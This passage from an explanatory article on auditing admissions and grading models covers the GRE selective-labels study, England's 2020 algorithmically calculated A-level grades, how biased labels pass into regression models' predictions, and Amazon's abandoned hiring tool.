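| Plus transcripts, letters, résumés and essays | 25%, 32% | 24%, 35% | 3.62, 3.64 | 0.028 | 9.5% |

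Adjusting for range restriction made the GRE look more useful. In the middle row, the GRE added 12 percentage points to R² among enrolled students and about 17 among all applicants. But the adjusted figures depend heavily on the imputation, because the "actual" grade for five in six applicants is a draw from a model trained on the enrolled students.

Even with the adjustment, the GRE improved the class only slightly. Adding GRE scores nearly doubled R² in the middle row but raised the average grade by 0.051 points, and the gain fell to 0.028 once the models could use the whole application. The mix of students by race, gender, nationality and earlier university was nearly identical with and without the GRE. The largest difference was that the models with GRE scores admitted slightly more men.

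### Why better predictions can change so little

Gaebler and colleagues explain the small gain with a formula:

gain in average grade = σ × (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × k

Here σ is the standard deviation of grades, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the correlations between actual grades and grades predicted with and without the GRE. The last term, k, is how far the top applicants' average prediction is above the average for all applicants, in standard deviations. If predictions follow a bell curve, k is 1.4 for the top 20% and 2.1 for the top 5%.

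If a class's predicted grades average k standard deviations above the mean, its actual grades will average only ρ × k standard deviations above the mean, because the predictions are imperfect. The formula gives the gain from using the GRE, which is the actual average for the class chosen with it minus the actual average for the class chosen without it.

In the middle row of the table, R² rises from 18.3% to 34.9%, but the correlation, which is its square root, rises only from 0.43 to 0.59. If grades had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the gain would be 0.3 × 0.16 × 1.4, or about 0.07 points. The simulation gave 0.051. The two are unlikely to match exactly because the formula assumes that grades follow a bell curve, but these grades can take only a few values. Gaebler and colleagues found that the formula and the simulations agreed well across the full range of admission rates.

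The formula also implies that a test matters more at a very selective college. Admitting 5% instead of 20% would increase the gain by half if everything else stayed the same.

Most applicants are also too far from the cutoff for a somewhat better prediction to change the decision. Gaebler and colleagues stress that nearly 90% of applicants would get the same decision either way. That figure makes the change sound smaller than it is, because most applicants are rejected under both policies. In the middle row, 13.4% of decisions differ, so 6.7% of the pool gain a place and 6.7% lose one. Since 20% of the pool get in, about a third of the places go to different people. The average grade barely changes because those who gain a place have expected grades only about 0.15 points higher than those they replace, which is less than half the gap between a B+ and an A−.

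A college that cares about its average grade can reasonably ignore a difference of that size. An auditor can't assume that group gaps will be equally stable, because a third of the places is enough to change the balance between men and women considerably. The researchers checked for such a change and didn't find one in this study.

### What if the missing students are different?

The main objection to imputation is that it assumes enrolled students and other applicants with the same recorded information would get the same grades on average. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails in the interview example above, where the rejected applicants had the same files as the admitted ones but would have done worse.

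Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that it is limited, because their model predicted the college's admissions decisions with an AUC of 89%. This means that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted applicant a higher chance of admission than a randomly chosen rejected one 89% of the time. If the recorded information explains the decisions this well, there is less room for unrecorded qualities to have influenced them.

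The figure is reassuring but leaves several gaps. Many of those random pairs are easy to rank, such as an outstanding applicant and a hopeless one, and officers may still have relied on unrecorded impressions for the close calls. A quality that rarely changed a decision could still strongly affect grades. Selection also depends on which admitted applicants enrol. The researchers' model of enrolment had an AUC of 78%, with a confidence interval from 68% to 89%, so more of that process remains unexplained.

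Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that researchers can determine an algorithm's accuracy and fairness if outcomes are missing at random and there is enough overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has a reasonable chance of having their outcome observed. Very predictable decisions reduce overlap, because the more reliably a college rejects a certain kind of applicant, the fewer similar students it has whose grades could show how that applicant would have done. In the GRE study, roughly half of the applicants had less than a 10% chance of enrolling.

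Gaebler and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once without that half and once with only enrolled students, whose grades don't need to be imputed. These results use the full application.

| Applicants included | Class average without GRE | Class average with GRE | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.62 | 3.64 | 0.028 | 0.017 to 0.040 |
| At least a 10% chance of enrolling | 3.67 | 3.69 | 0.022 | 0.005 to 0.039 |
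| Enrolled only | 3.72 | 3.74 | 0.014 | −0.016 to 0.044 |

All three gains are small, which supports the main finding. But the enrolled-only result isn't an independent check, because avoiding imputation brings back range restriction. The college considered GRE scores when it admitted these students, so those with low scores probably had other strengths, which would make the GRE look less useful than it is. The interval also includes both no gain and a gain larger than the main estimate.

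The best argument offered for the finding is that it compares two policies, admission with and without the GRE. If the imputed grades of rejected applicants are all 0.2 points too high, the error affects both admitted classes about equally and mostly cancels out. An unrecorded quality would overturn the finding only if it distorted one policy's results much more than the other's.

This argument doesn't apply to a comparison of men and women. In the interview example, the imputation error was the same for both groups and still created a gap, because the college had rejected more of the women.

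*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit. It uses the records of 14,620 enrolled students to test whether the SAT and ACT understate the preparation of disadvantaged students. If they did, these students would get better college grades than others with the same score. The study found no sign of this. Among students with an SAT score of 1400, those from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups averaged about 0.11 grade points lower than the others. Friedman and colleagues note that this comparison is valid if the unrecorded factors behind admission are related to scores in the same way in every group. If the colleges weighed those factors differently for different groups, some or all of the gap could come from selection, as in Weissman's argument about physics programs.

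An auditor who doesn't want to assume that grades are missing at random can report a range for the share of applicants who are qualified. Suppose 100 women apply, 20 enrol, and 15 of those do well. The other 80 might all have done badly or all have done well, so the share of qualified women is between 15% and 95%. A range that wide is rarely conclusive by itself, but Liu and colleagues show that it can sometimes be enough to reject an algorithm. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates. For some algorithms, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

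## What happened when England replaced cancelled exams with calculated grades?

On 18 March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. They included A-levels, the subject exams that most English university applicants take at 18 and that universities use to decide who gets a place. The true label, the grade each student would have earned in the exam, was therefore missing for every student. A college that lacks grades for the applicants it rejected can still check its estimates against the students who enrolled, but England had no exam grades from that summer to check against.

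England replaced exam grades with two proxies, which its exams regulator, Ofqual, describes in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then produced "calculated grades", mostly from the rankings and each school's past results. These were the official results for four days in August, until a public outcry forced the government and Ofqual to give students their teachers' grades instead.

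### Why teachers' grades looked too high

Teachers had been predicting grades for years, so researchers knew roughly how accurate the predictions were. According to Ofqual, about half are right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. In 2011, teachers estimated grades for 332,300 students taking one exam board's English GCSE, an exam for 16-year-olds. They expected 77% of the students to get a C or better, but only 65% did. This gap is probably larger than usual, because the government judged schools on how many students reached a C.

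Teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their exact grades. In recent studies, their estimates correlate with actual grades at between 0.76 and 0.85. A teacher who overrates everyone by one grade gets every grade wrong but still ranks the class correctly. Ofqual therefore built its model on teachers' rankings and, for most classes, ignored their estimated grades.

In 2020, teachers gave an A or A* (the top grade) to 37.7% of A-level entries, compared with 25.2% in the 2019 exams. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a "good day". Some students have a bad day every year, but teachers can't know in advance which ones will. Each prediction could therefore be reasonable even though together they were far too high. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a student with strict teachers would have lost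 out to an equally good student elsewhere.

### From a school's past results to a student's grade

The exam boards calculated grades separately for each subject in each school:

1. They took the school's A-level results in the subject from the previous three years and found the share of students who got each grade or higher.
2. They divided students nationally into ten bands by average GCSE grade, and found how often students in each band had gone on to earn each A-level grade.
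3. They applied these national rates to the school's past students, then to its 2020 students. The difference showed how much better or worse the new class should do, judging by its GCSEs.
4. They added this difference to the school's past results, scaling it down if some students had no GCSE record.
5. They handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to this formula:

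predicted share = past share + r × (expected share for 2020 students − expected share for past students)

Here r is the proportion of students with GCSE records, either in the 2020 class or among the past students, whichever is lower.

In an invented example, a history class has 20 students, and 60 students at the school took the subject in the previous three years. GCSE records exist for 18 of the 20 and 57 of the 60, so r is 0.9.

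| Grade | Past share at this grade or higher | Expected, past students | Expected, 2020 students | Predicted share | Ranks given this grade by the model | Ranks given this grade by teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 4% | 6% | 6.8% | 1 | 1–2 |
| A | 20% | 18% | 23% | 24.5% | 2–5 | 3–7 |
| B | 50% | 45% | 55% | 59.0% | 6–12 | 8–14 |
| C | 80% | 75% | 80% | 84.5% | 13–17 | 15–19 |
| D | 95% | 92% | 94% | 96.8% | 18–19 | 20 |
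| E | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 20 | None |

For a B or higher, the predicted share is 50 + 0.9 × (55 − 45), or 59%. That is 11.8 students, which rounds to 12. The top five already have an A* or an A, so the students ranked 6th to 12th get a B.

Eight of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers gave them, and nobody gets a higher one. The student ranked last gets an E because three of the school's 60 past students got an E. The teachers gave that student a D, but their grade has no effect on the result.

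The model could also lower an outstanding student's grade. Suppose nobody at this school had ever earned an A*. The predicted share of A*s would have to reach 2.5%, or half a student, before anyone in the class could get one. In Ofqual's example national table, 36% of students in the top GCSE band earned an A*, so one such student would raise the class's predicted share by about two points. If the rest of the class resembled earlier ones, that wouldn't be enough, and the student would get an A however good their work was.

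The boards then spread the students within each grade over an artificial scale of 100 marks and moved the grade boundaries for the whole country until each subject's national results matched a forecast based on GCSEs. In the invented class, the student ranked 12th is about four marks above the boundary for a B, and would get a C if the national boundary rose by five marks.

### The exception for small classes

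Past results are a poor guide when a school has only a handful of students in a subject. The model therefore gave weight to teachers' grades in small classes, using an average of the current and past numbers:

N = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ current students + 1 ÷ past students)

The boards used the teachers' grades if N was below 5, ignored them if it was above 15, and blended the two distributions of grades in between. A class of 6 with 18 past students has an N of 9, so its teachers' grades get a weight of 60%. The history class has an N of 30, so its teachers' grades get no weight.

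Ofqual knew that this would favour small classes. It could have lowered grades in larger classes to keep the national total steady, but decided that would be unfair to those students. The effect varied greatly by subject. The model alone set the distribution of grades in 71% of schools teaching maths, but in 3% of those teaching music and 2% of those teaching German. The share of entries graded A or higher rose by 0.8 percentage points in maths, 16.5 in music and 13.3 in German.

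The rise in top grades also varied by type of school. The share of grades at A or higher rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent schools, which charge fees, but only from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges, so the gap widened from 23.4 to 27.8 points. The rule for small classes probably explains much of the difference. It didn't depend on the type of school, but small classes are more common at independent schools, so more of their students got the generous label. Ofqual points out that changes differ by type of school in a normal year too, but the year before they ranged only from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.8.

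### The test on 2019 results

Ofqual tested eleven versions of its model by using results from earlier years to predict the 2019 grades, then comparing the predictions with the grades students had earned. The version it chose was among the most accurate and was easier for the exam boards to run. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, it predicted more than 90% of students' results to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It predicted the exact grade about as often as ordinary exam grades match a senior examiner's marking.

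Being within one grade is a lenient standard for university admissions, since a student who gets a B instead of an A can lose a place. The bigger weakness is that Ofqual had no comparable teacher rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. The test therefore used part of the result it was meant to predict. It showed how well the model predicted the number of each grade in a school, but not how often the right students would get them.

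Suppose the teachers of the history class mistakenly rank the sixth-best student fifth. Two students get the wrong grade, but the school's total for each grade is still correct. Such mistakes were probably common, since the correlation between teachers' estimates and exam grades was around 0.8. Ofqual acknowledges that the comparison with ordinary marking assumes the teachers' rankings are correct.

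The same problem limits the test's use as a check for bias. Ofqual checked a few subjects to see whether predictions were less accurate for schools with more girls, poorer students or ethnic minority students, and found mostly tiny effects. The largest was in GCSE history, where schools with a ten-point higher share of White students on free school meals had predictions 1.6 points too high. But if teachers tend to rank girls too low, the test couldn't have detected it, because it ranked students by their exam marks. A second analysis used teachers' rankings from 2020, but there were no exam results that year to compare them with.

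### How the benchmark changed the finding

The model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers submitted, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all entries fell by two or more.

Ofqual looked for bias by comparing gaps between groups in the calculated grades with those in the 2018 and 2019 exams. For example, girls' lead over boys in the share getting a C or higher was 3.8 percentage points in 2018, 4.3 in 2019 and 5.9 in the calculated grades. For an A or higher, the gap between students who were and weren't eligible for free school meals was 6.8 points in 2018, 6.1 in 2019 and 7.1 in the calculated grades. Ofqual regarded such changes as normal fluctuations and found "no evidence" that the grading process had introduced bias. But two earlier years give little basis for judging what is normal, and the girls' lead grew by about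 three times as much as it had the year before.

The model was also likely to pass this kind of test because it tied each school's grades to its own past results. Gaps between schools would mostly carry over, whether or not they were fair. Ofqual said openly that standardisation should neither reduce existing inequalities nor make them worse.

Using a different benchmark changes the result. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) divides students into three groups by how deprived their neighbourhood is. "CAGs" are the teachers' grades, and the "final grades" here are the calculated ones. The table shows the least deprived group's lead over the most deprived, in percentage points.

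| Grades | A* | A or higher | B or higher | C or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 exams | 2.8 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| 2019 exams | 3.0 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Calculated grades, 2020 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 6.4 |

A critic of the model could point to the last column, which compares the calculated grades with the teachers' grades. The model cut the share of students with a C or higher by 10.4 points in the poorest group and 8.3 in the richest, so the gap between them grew from 4.3 to 6.4 points. A defender could reply that the gap was still smaller than in the 2019 exams, when it was 7.6 points. For grades of A or higher, the model narrowed the gap even compared with the teachers' grades, from 8.4 points to 7.3.

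A critic who concludes from the teachers' grades that the model was biased against poorer students has to assume that teachers overrated poorer and better-off students equally. Ofqual doubts this, citing research that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students more. According to Ofqual's wider evidence review, this pattern seems to reverse among high achievers, and researchers still need to measure these effects properly.

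Ofqual also argues that richer students had less room to gain because more of them would have got good grades anyway. The figures are consistent with this. The share of students below a C was lower under the teachers' grades than in the 2019 exams, by 45% in the poorest group and 46% in the richest. Teachers may have been equally generous to both groups, which would have narrowed the gap because more of the poorer students got below a C in 2019.

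The defender has to assume that the gap in 2020 would have been the same as in 2019. That is plausible, but the gap had grown by half a point between 2018 and 2019 without any change in grading method.

Neither comparison can reveal errors in the teachers' rankings. The model preserved the order of students within each school, so if a teacher ranked a student from a poorer family too low, both the teachers' grades and the calculated grades contain that mistake.

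### The reversal

The argument for the calculated grades was that they kept standards steady. The education secretary had told the regulator to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years, and the calculated grades, with 27.6% at A or higher, came much closer to this than teachers' grades did. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) told schools that universities and employers could be confident the results "carry the same currency" as other years'. Standardisation also protected students whose teachers had graded strictly. In Ofqual's public consultation, 54% of respondents agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades.

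Opponents objected to judging students by other people's results. One email in *John Dickens* (2021), Schools Week's collection of emails released after a freedom of information request, warned that the method would rely on schools' past attainment "and not on individual merit" and that improving schools would suffer. Ofqual had considered adjusting for improvement but found that trends rarely last. Only 0.8% of schools and colleges had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. This is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend, but it doesn't help a student whose class really was better than earlier ones.

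The calculated grades were probably closer to the national totals that exams would have produced, since the teachers' totals were far above those of any recent year. But universities admit individuals, and a student who wrongly gets a B isn't helped by someone elsewhere wrongly getting an A. The model used some individual evidence, because teachers could consider mock exams and classwork when they ranked their students, but it discarded their judgment of how good the class was overall and how far apart the students were.

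Students received the calculated grades on 13 August. The public lacked confidence in them, according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), and on 17 August Ofqual announced that exam boards would issue new grades based on teachers' judgments. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that students could keep their calculated grade if it was higher.

Taking the higher of two imperfect grades adds an upward bias. Suppose two independent estimates are each equally likely to be one grade too high or one too low. Each is right on average, but the higher of the two is too high three-quarters of the time, and half a grade too high on average. This had little effect in 2020 because the model had raised few grades. The final results were nearly the same as the teachers' grades, and so about as overgenerous.

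### Later evidence and the grades of 2021

Stratton, Zanin and Noden examined the teachers' grades for the regulator in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (2021). They found that the grades averaged about half a grade higher than earlier results, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021), but that most relationships between grades and school and student characteristics had stayed stable.

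In a separate analysis, summarised in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), the regulator found that the calculated grades would have preserved earlier group patterns more closely than either the teachers' grades or the final ones. This favours the model only if the earlier patterns are the right target. Using teachers' grades mainly raised results across the board, which suggests that any favouritism towards particular groups was small by comparison.

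The analysis did find one group whose grades may have been disproportionately high. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* reports that the group accounted for about 6,300 GCSE entries. These students had low earlier attainment and no recorded socioeconomic status, and most were at independent schools. The effect was equally noticeable in the teachers', calculated and final grades, so it showed up only when these were compared with earlier exam results.

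In 2021 the government cancelled exams again, but this time it used no national model to override teachers' grades. Teachers assessed the standard of the work students had produced on the parts of the course they had been taught, rather than forecasting exam results as they had in 2020. An A therefore means something different in 2019, 2020 and 2021, although it looks the same in a university's admissions data.

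## How does bias in the label enter a model's predictions?

England could not measure the errors in its substitutes for exam grades because it had no grades to compare them with. Isley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding errors of a known size to the officers' scores (Y) for 1,112 applicants. The resulting proxy label (Y') raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. They trained models on Y' and ran a correspondence audit on those models.

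Researchers found that a model inherits a bias against a group from its labels to the extent that the application reveals who belongs to that group. They also showed that a model can fail a bias audit even when its labels are fair.

### Training on the biased scores

The model is a weighted sum of each applicant's roughly 1,000 features, nearly all of them from text embeddings:

predicted score = starting value + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

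With almost as many features as applicants, an ordinary regression could match the training labels very closely by exploiting coincidences, and would then do badly on new applicants. Isley and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise this total:

sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of squared weights

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero, so the model relies less on any one coincidence.

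They split the applicants into ten parts and predicted the scores in each part with a model trained on the other nine, so no applicant's score was predicted by a model trained on their own label. They chose λ by a further ten-way split within each set of nine parts. They also rescaled the predictions, since ridge regression tends to pull them towards the average. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

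This procedure, called cross-validation, doesn't protect against label bias, because the labels set aside for testing favour men too.

### From label error to audit bias

The audit bias is the average difference in score between the male and female versions of a file. Proposition 2 in the paper gives this bias for an ideal model with unlimited data. Such a model predicts the average label of all applicants with the same features.

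Let R stand for an applicant's features and B for the error in their label, so that Y' = Y + B. Four more symbols are needed:

- μ(R) is the average true score of applicants with features R, which is what an ideal model trained on the true label would predict.
- ν(R) is their average proxy score, which is what an ideal model trained on the proxy would predict.
- π(R) is the probability that an applicant with features R is male.
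- β_m and β_f are the average label errors for men and for women.

The derivation takes four steps.

1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

   ν(R) = μ(R) + average of B among applicants with features R

2. Those applicants are a mix of men and women. If label error depends only on group, the men's errors average β_m and the women's average β_f, whatever the features are:

   ν(R) = μ(R) + β_m × π(R) + β_f × (1 − π(R))

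3. Collecting the terms that contain π(R) gives:

   ν(R) = μ(R) + β_f + (β_m − β_f) × π(R)

4. Now apply this to the male and female versions of every file, subtract, and average. The lone β_f is the same for both versions, so it cancels:

   bias of ν = bias of μ + (β_m − β_f) × average of [π(male version) − π(female version)]

Training a model on the proxy instead of the true label therefore changes its audit bias by the group difference in label error times the shift in the predicted probability of being male. In this experiment, the label error is b for men (β_m) and −b for women (β_f), so the group difference is 2b.

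For example, suppose a model trained on true scores would give both the male and female versions of a file a 14. Let b be 1, and let the probability of being male be 0.95 for the male version and 0.05 for the female version. The expected label error is then 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9 for the male version and 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 for the female version. A model trained on the biased labels therefore predicts 14.9 and 13.1, a difference of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points, matching the formula.

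The random part of the label errors doesn't appear in the formula, because an ideal model averages it away.

With the limited data available to real models, the result still holds almost exactly for ridge regression. If λ stays fixed, training on Y + B gives the same weights as training one model on Y and another on B, then adding their weights. Apart from random noise, B depends only on gender, so the model trained on B is a gender predictor multiplied by 2b. A model trained on the biased scores is therefore the sum of a model of quality and a model of gender. Isley and colleagues got similar results with LASSO, another penalised regression. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, matched the formula less closely because their predictions aren't a linear function of the labels.

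### When label error depends on more than group

The derivation depends on the assumption in step 2 that, within each sex, the error is unrelated to what is in the file. A woman with an economics degree must therefore lose as much on average as one with a history degree. Isley and colleagues built their errors to meet this condition, but real officers' errors may well not meet it. For instance, an officer might doubt women's mathematical ability only when their transcripts contain little mathematics.

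More generally, without that assumption, the label adds to the audit bias the difference between the average error for files like the male version and that for files like the female version. If officers overrate something the swap doesn't change, such as an applicant's major (which Isley and colleagues also tried), this difference can be zero, and the audit may miss the bias.

### The size of the bias

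Isley and colleagues estimate that the model's bias when trained on the true scores is −0.64 ± 0.56 points, which means that it slightly favours women. Changing a file from female to male raises the predicted probability of being male by 0.91 ± 0.01. The formula then becomes:

audit bias = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

| Average advantage for men (b) | Gap added to the labels (2b) | Bias that comes from the labels | Total audit bias |
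|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 5.00 | 4.55 | 3.91 |

The model reproduces 91% of the gap in the labels. It scores the male version of a file about 1.2 points higher than the female version at b = 1, and about 3.9 points higher at b = 2.5. Isley and colleagues measured biases in the trained models that broadly followed these predictions.

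Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the baseline. Its margin of 0.56 gives a range of 0.6 to 1.7 points at b = 1, and 3.3 to 4.5 at b = 2.5. The paper doesn't specify whether its margins are one standard error or two. If 0.56 is one standard error, the baseline could easily be zero. If it is two, the model trained on true scores probably favours women a little.

At b = 0.35, the labels favour men by 0.7 points, but the model would pass the audit because its baseline bias in favour of women cancels out the bias it learns from the labels. So a result near zero doesn't show that the labels are fair, and a positive result can understate their bias. At b = 1, the labels contribute 1.82 points, but the audit measures only 1.18.

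Isley and colleagues also simulated a college that admits the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. The share of women in the admitted class fell steeply as b grew and was effectively zero at b = 2.5. Its average true score also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

A bias of this size can reverse the order of two applicants. Suppose a model trained on true scores would predict 16 for a woman and 12 for a man. If the features reveal gender almost perfectly, training on the proxy at b = 2.5 changes these predictions to about 13.5 and 14.5. This is a five-point shift in the man's favor, and few women lead by more than that because most applicants' true scores are between 10 and 17.

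A separate experiment on job applications found a similar loss of qualified women. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used 24,000 artificial CVs, each with an unbiased score and a gender-biased one. They trained neural networks on the biased scores and checked how many of the 100 best candidates by unbiased score also ranked in each model's top 100. With the same embedding model that Isley and colleagues used, 96% of the best men did, but only 47% of the best women.

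| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| In the true top 100 | 51 | 49 |
| In the model's top 100 | 25 | 75 |
| In both | 24 | 47 |

These counts follow from the percentages that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys report. Of the 25 women the model picked, 24 belonged in the top 100, compared with fewer than two-thirds of the men it picked. Women in effect had to meet a higher standard to be picked. The model would probably have been even more unequal if the researchers hadn't chosen its settings partly to keep men's and women's predicted scores similar.

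### Why leaving gender out doesn't help

The admissions models had no column for gender, but when Isley and colleagues trained a model to predict gender from the embeddings, it had an AUC of 99.6% ± 0.3%, which means it separated men from women almost perfectly. Recommendation letters are full of "he" and "she", résumés have names at the top, and the embeddings preserve this information. If separating men from women would lower a regression's errors, the regression can do so through a combination of the other features, even if nobody intends it.

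The same can happen with race. Models predicted race from the embeddings with an AUC of 91.9% ± 3.0% among domestic applicants. When the researchers created labels that favoured white applicants, models trained on the embeddings reproduced that bias too. The researchers had no versions of the files with altered signals of race, so they could show this bias only in admission outcomes.

A high AUC doesn't determine the size of the audit bias, though, because the AUC measures how well everything in the file reveals gender, and the auditor changes only some of the words. Isley and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open-source embedding model, mxbai-embed-large-v1, whose embeddings predicted gender almost as well, with an AUC of 98.2%. But swapping the gender signals moved the predicted probability by only 0.67, so each point of b would add about 1.3 points of audit bias instead of 1.8.

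Other words can also reveal gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested nine embedding models and could predict gender from the original biographies with 97% to nearly 100% accuracy. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, accuracy was still 75% to 80%. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes a similar test on real letters for a medical residency program. After the researchers replaced all names and gendered pronouns with female equivalents, models still identified the applicant's gender 63% of the time. That is much less reliable, but it still shows that the letters described men and women in somewhat different language.

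If a model picks up gender from language that a correspondence audit leaves unchanged, it can pass on label bias that the audit won't detect. This is also a problem for methods that remove signals of gender from the inputs.

### When a model can't tell the groups apart

In medical images, the effect of false labels depended on separability, meaning how well a model can identify a person's group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, had already used the reasoning in step 2, treating each prediction as a mix of the predictions for each group. They relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy in five sets of medical images. Depending on the images and the groups, the AUC for predicting group ranged from 0.64, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays. Where this AUC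 was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more as the groups became easier to identify, while accuracy for the other group mostly changed little.

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) relabelled some dense breast tissue as not dense in mammograms from one make of scanner. The models could identify the make perfectly. When the false labels were on the Fujifilm images, which made up under 3% of the total, the true positive rate for those images fell from 92% to 75% but hardly changed for the other two makes. The researchers then divided all the images at random into three groups, which no model could tell apart, and put false labels in one group. The true positive rate stayed at about 91% in all three.

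In this random version, the groups stayed equal even when the false labels did harm. The model produces a probability, and someone must choose the cutoff above which it counts as positive. When Stanley and colleagues also used biased labels to choose the cutoff, the true positive rate fell to about 83% in every group. An audit that only compared groups would find no gap, although the model had become worse for everyone.

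A college that admits a fixed number of applicants doesn't need labels to set its cutoff, so it would avoid this last problem. The college could still have the problem if it used old labels to choose a minimum predicted score and rejected everyone below it.

### How a model with fair labels can fail an audit

The baseline of −0.64 is odd at first sight. If the officers' scores are the true label, a model trained on them has no label error to inherit, yet it gives the female version of a file a higher score. Proposition 3 offers an explanation. For a linear model, it breaks down the audit bias by feature:

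audit bias = s₁ × w₁ + s₂ × w₂ + …

Here s₁ is the average change in feature 1 when the auditor turns a female version into a male one, and w₁ is the feature's weight in a least-squares regression on the true label. In matrix notation the weights are Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y), which has no term for label error. A feature contributes to the bias if the swap changes it and it helps predict the true score.

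A signal of gender can help a model predict a fair score when the model lacks another relevant feature. Suppose the officers give every applicant with public service experience a 14 and everyone else a 12, regardless of gender. Suppose also that more women than men have this experience, and that the model has no feature that records it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share with public service experience | 60% | 20% |
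| True score with experience | 14 | 14 |
| True score without experience | 12 | 12 |
| Average true score | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Model's prediction for everyone in the group | 13.2 | 12.4 |

The model uses gender as a stand-in for public service. Changing a woman's file to a man's lowers the prediction by 0.8 points, so the audit bias is −0.8. If the features included public service, its weight would be 2, the weight on gender would fall to zero, and the audit bias would be zero.

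The first model should fail the audit because it gives different scores to two applicants with the same file and gets individual scores wrong. A man with public service experience gets 12.4 when he deserves 14, and a woman without it gets 13.2 when she deserves 12. However, it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the officers were biased.

Isley and colleagues think something similar explains their baseline's bias against men. The bias almost disappeared when they added features that the embeddings capture poorly, including information about past students' performance. When they adjusted for features that the admissions staff consider relevant, the officers' scores were 0.17 points higher for men than for women (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41), so there is no sign that the officers favoured women.

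This is reasonable evidence against a bias towards women in the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are fair. The interval includes an advantage for men of up to 0.4 points. Some features also depend on other people's opinions, such as how strongly a recommender endorsed the applicant. If recommenders underrate women, adjusting for their endorsements would hide the effect.

### Amazon's hiring tool

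The best-known case of apparent label bias may have had the same cause. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the work, describes how a team at Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms, using résumés from the previous ten years, most of which came from men.

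By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the particular terms it had found, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways, because the 50,000 terms probably included many other clues to an applicant's gender.

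Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. A more basic problem with the models was that they often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

Most accounts attribute the bias to the historical data. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an American Civil Liberties Union article, Goodman argues that a tool which looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. That would explain the penalty against women if the tool scored résumés higher for resembling those of past applicants or employees. But if it predicted who had been hired, a shortage of women in the data would not be enough to explain the penalty. The data would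 give the model no basis for marking women down if the company had hired them as often as men with similar résumés, however few women applied.

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Isley and colleagues also presented the penalty as an apparent result of biased hiring data. In the December version, after adding Proposition 3, they suggest a missing feature as an alternative explanation. The models may have lacked information about some qualification that was more common among the men who applied, and used words like "women's" as a sign of its absence. Dastin reports that the models gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as the ability to write code in various languages. A list of terms records whether someone mentions a language but not how well they use it, so the models may well have lacked the details that distinguish good programmers. But the explanation also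 requires that these details differed between the men and women who applied to Amazon, which nobody has shown.

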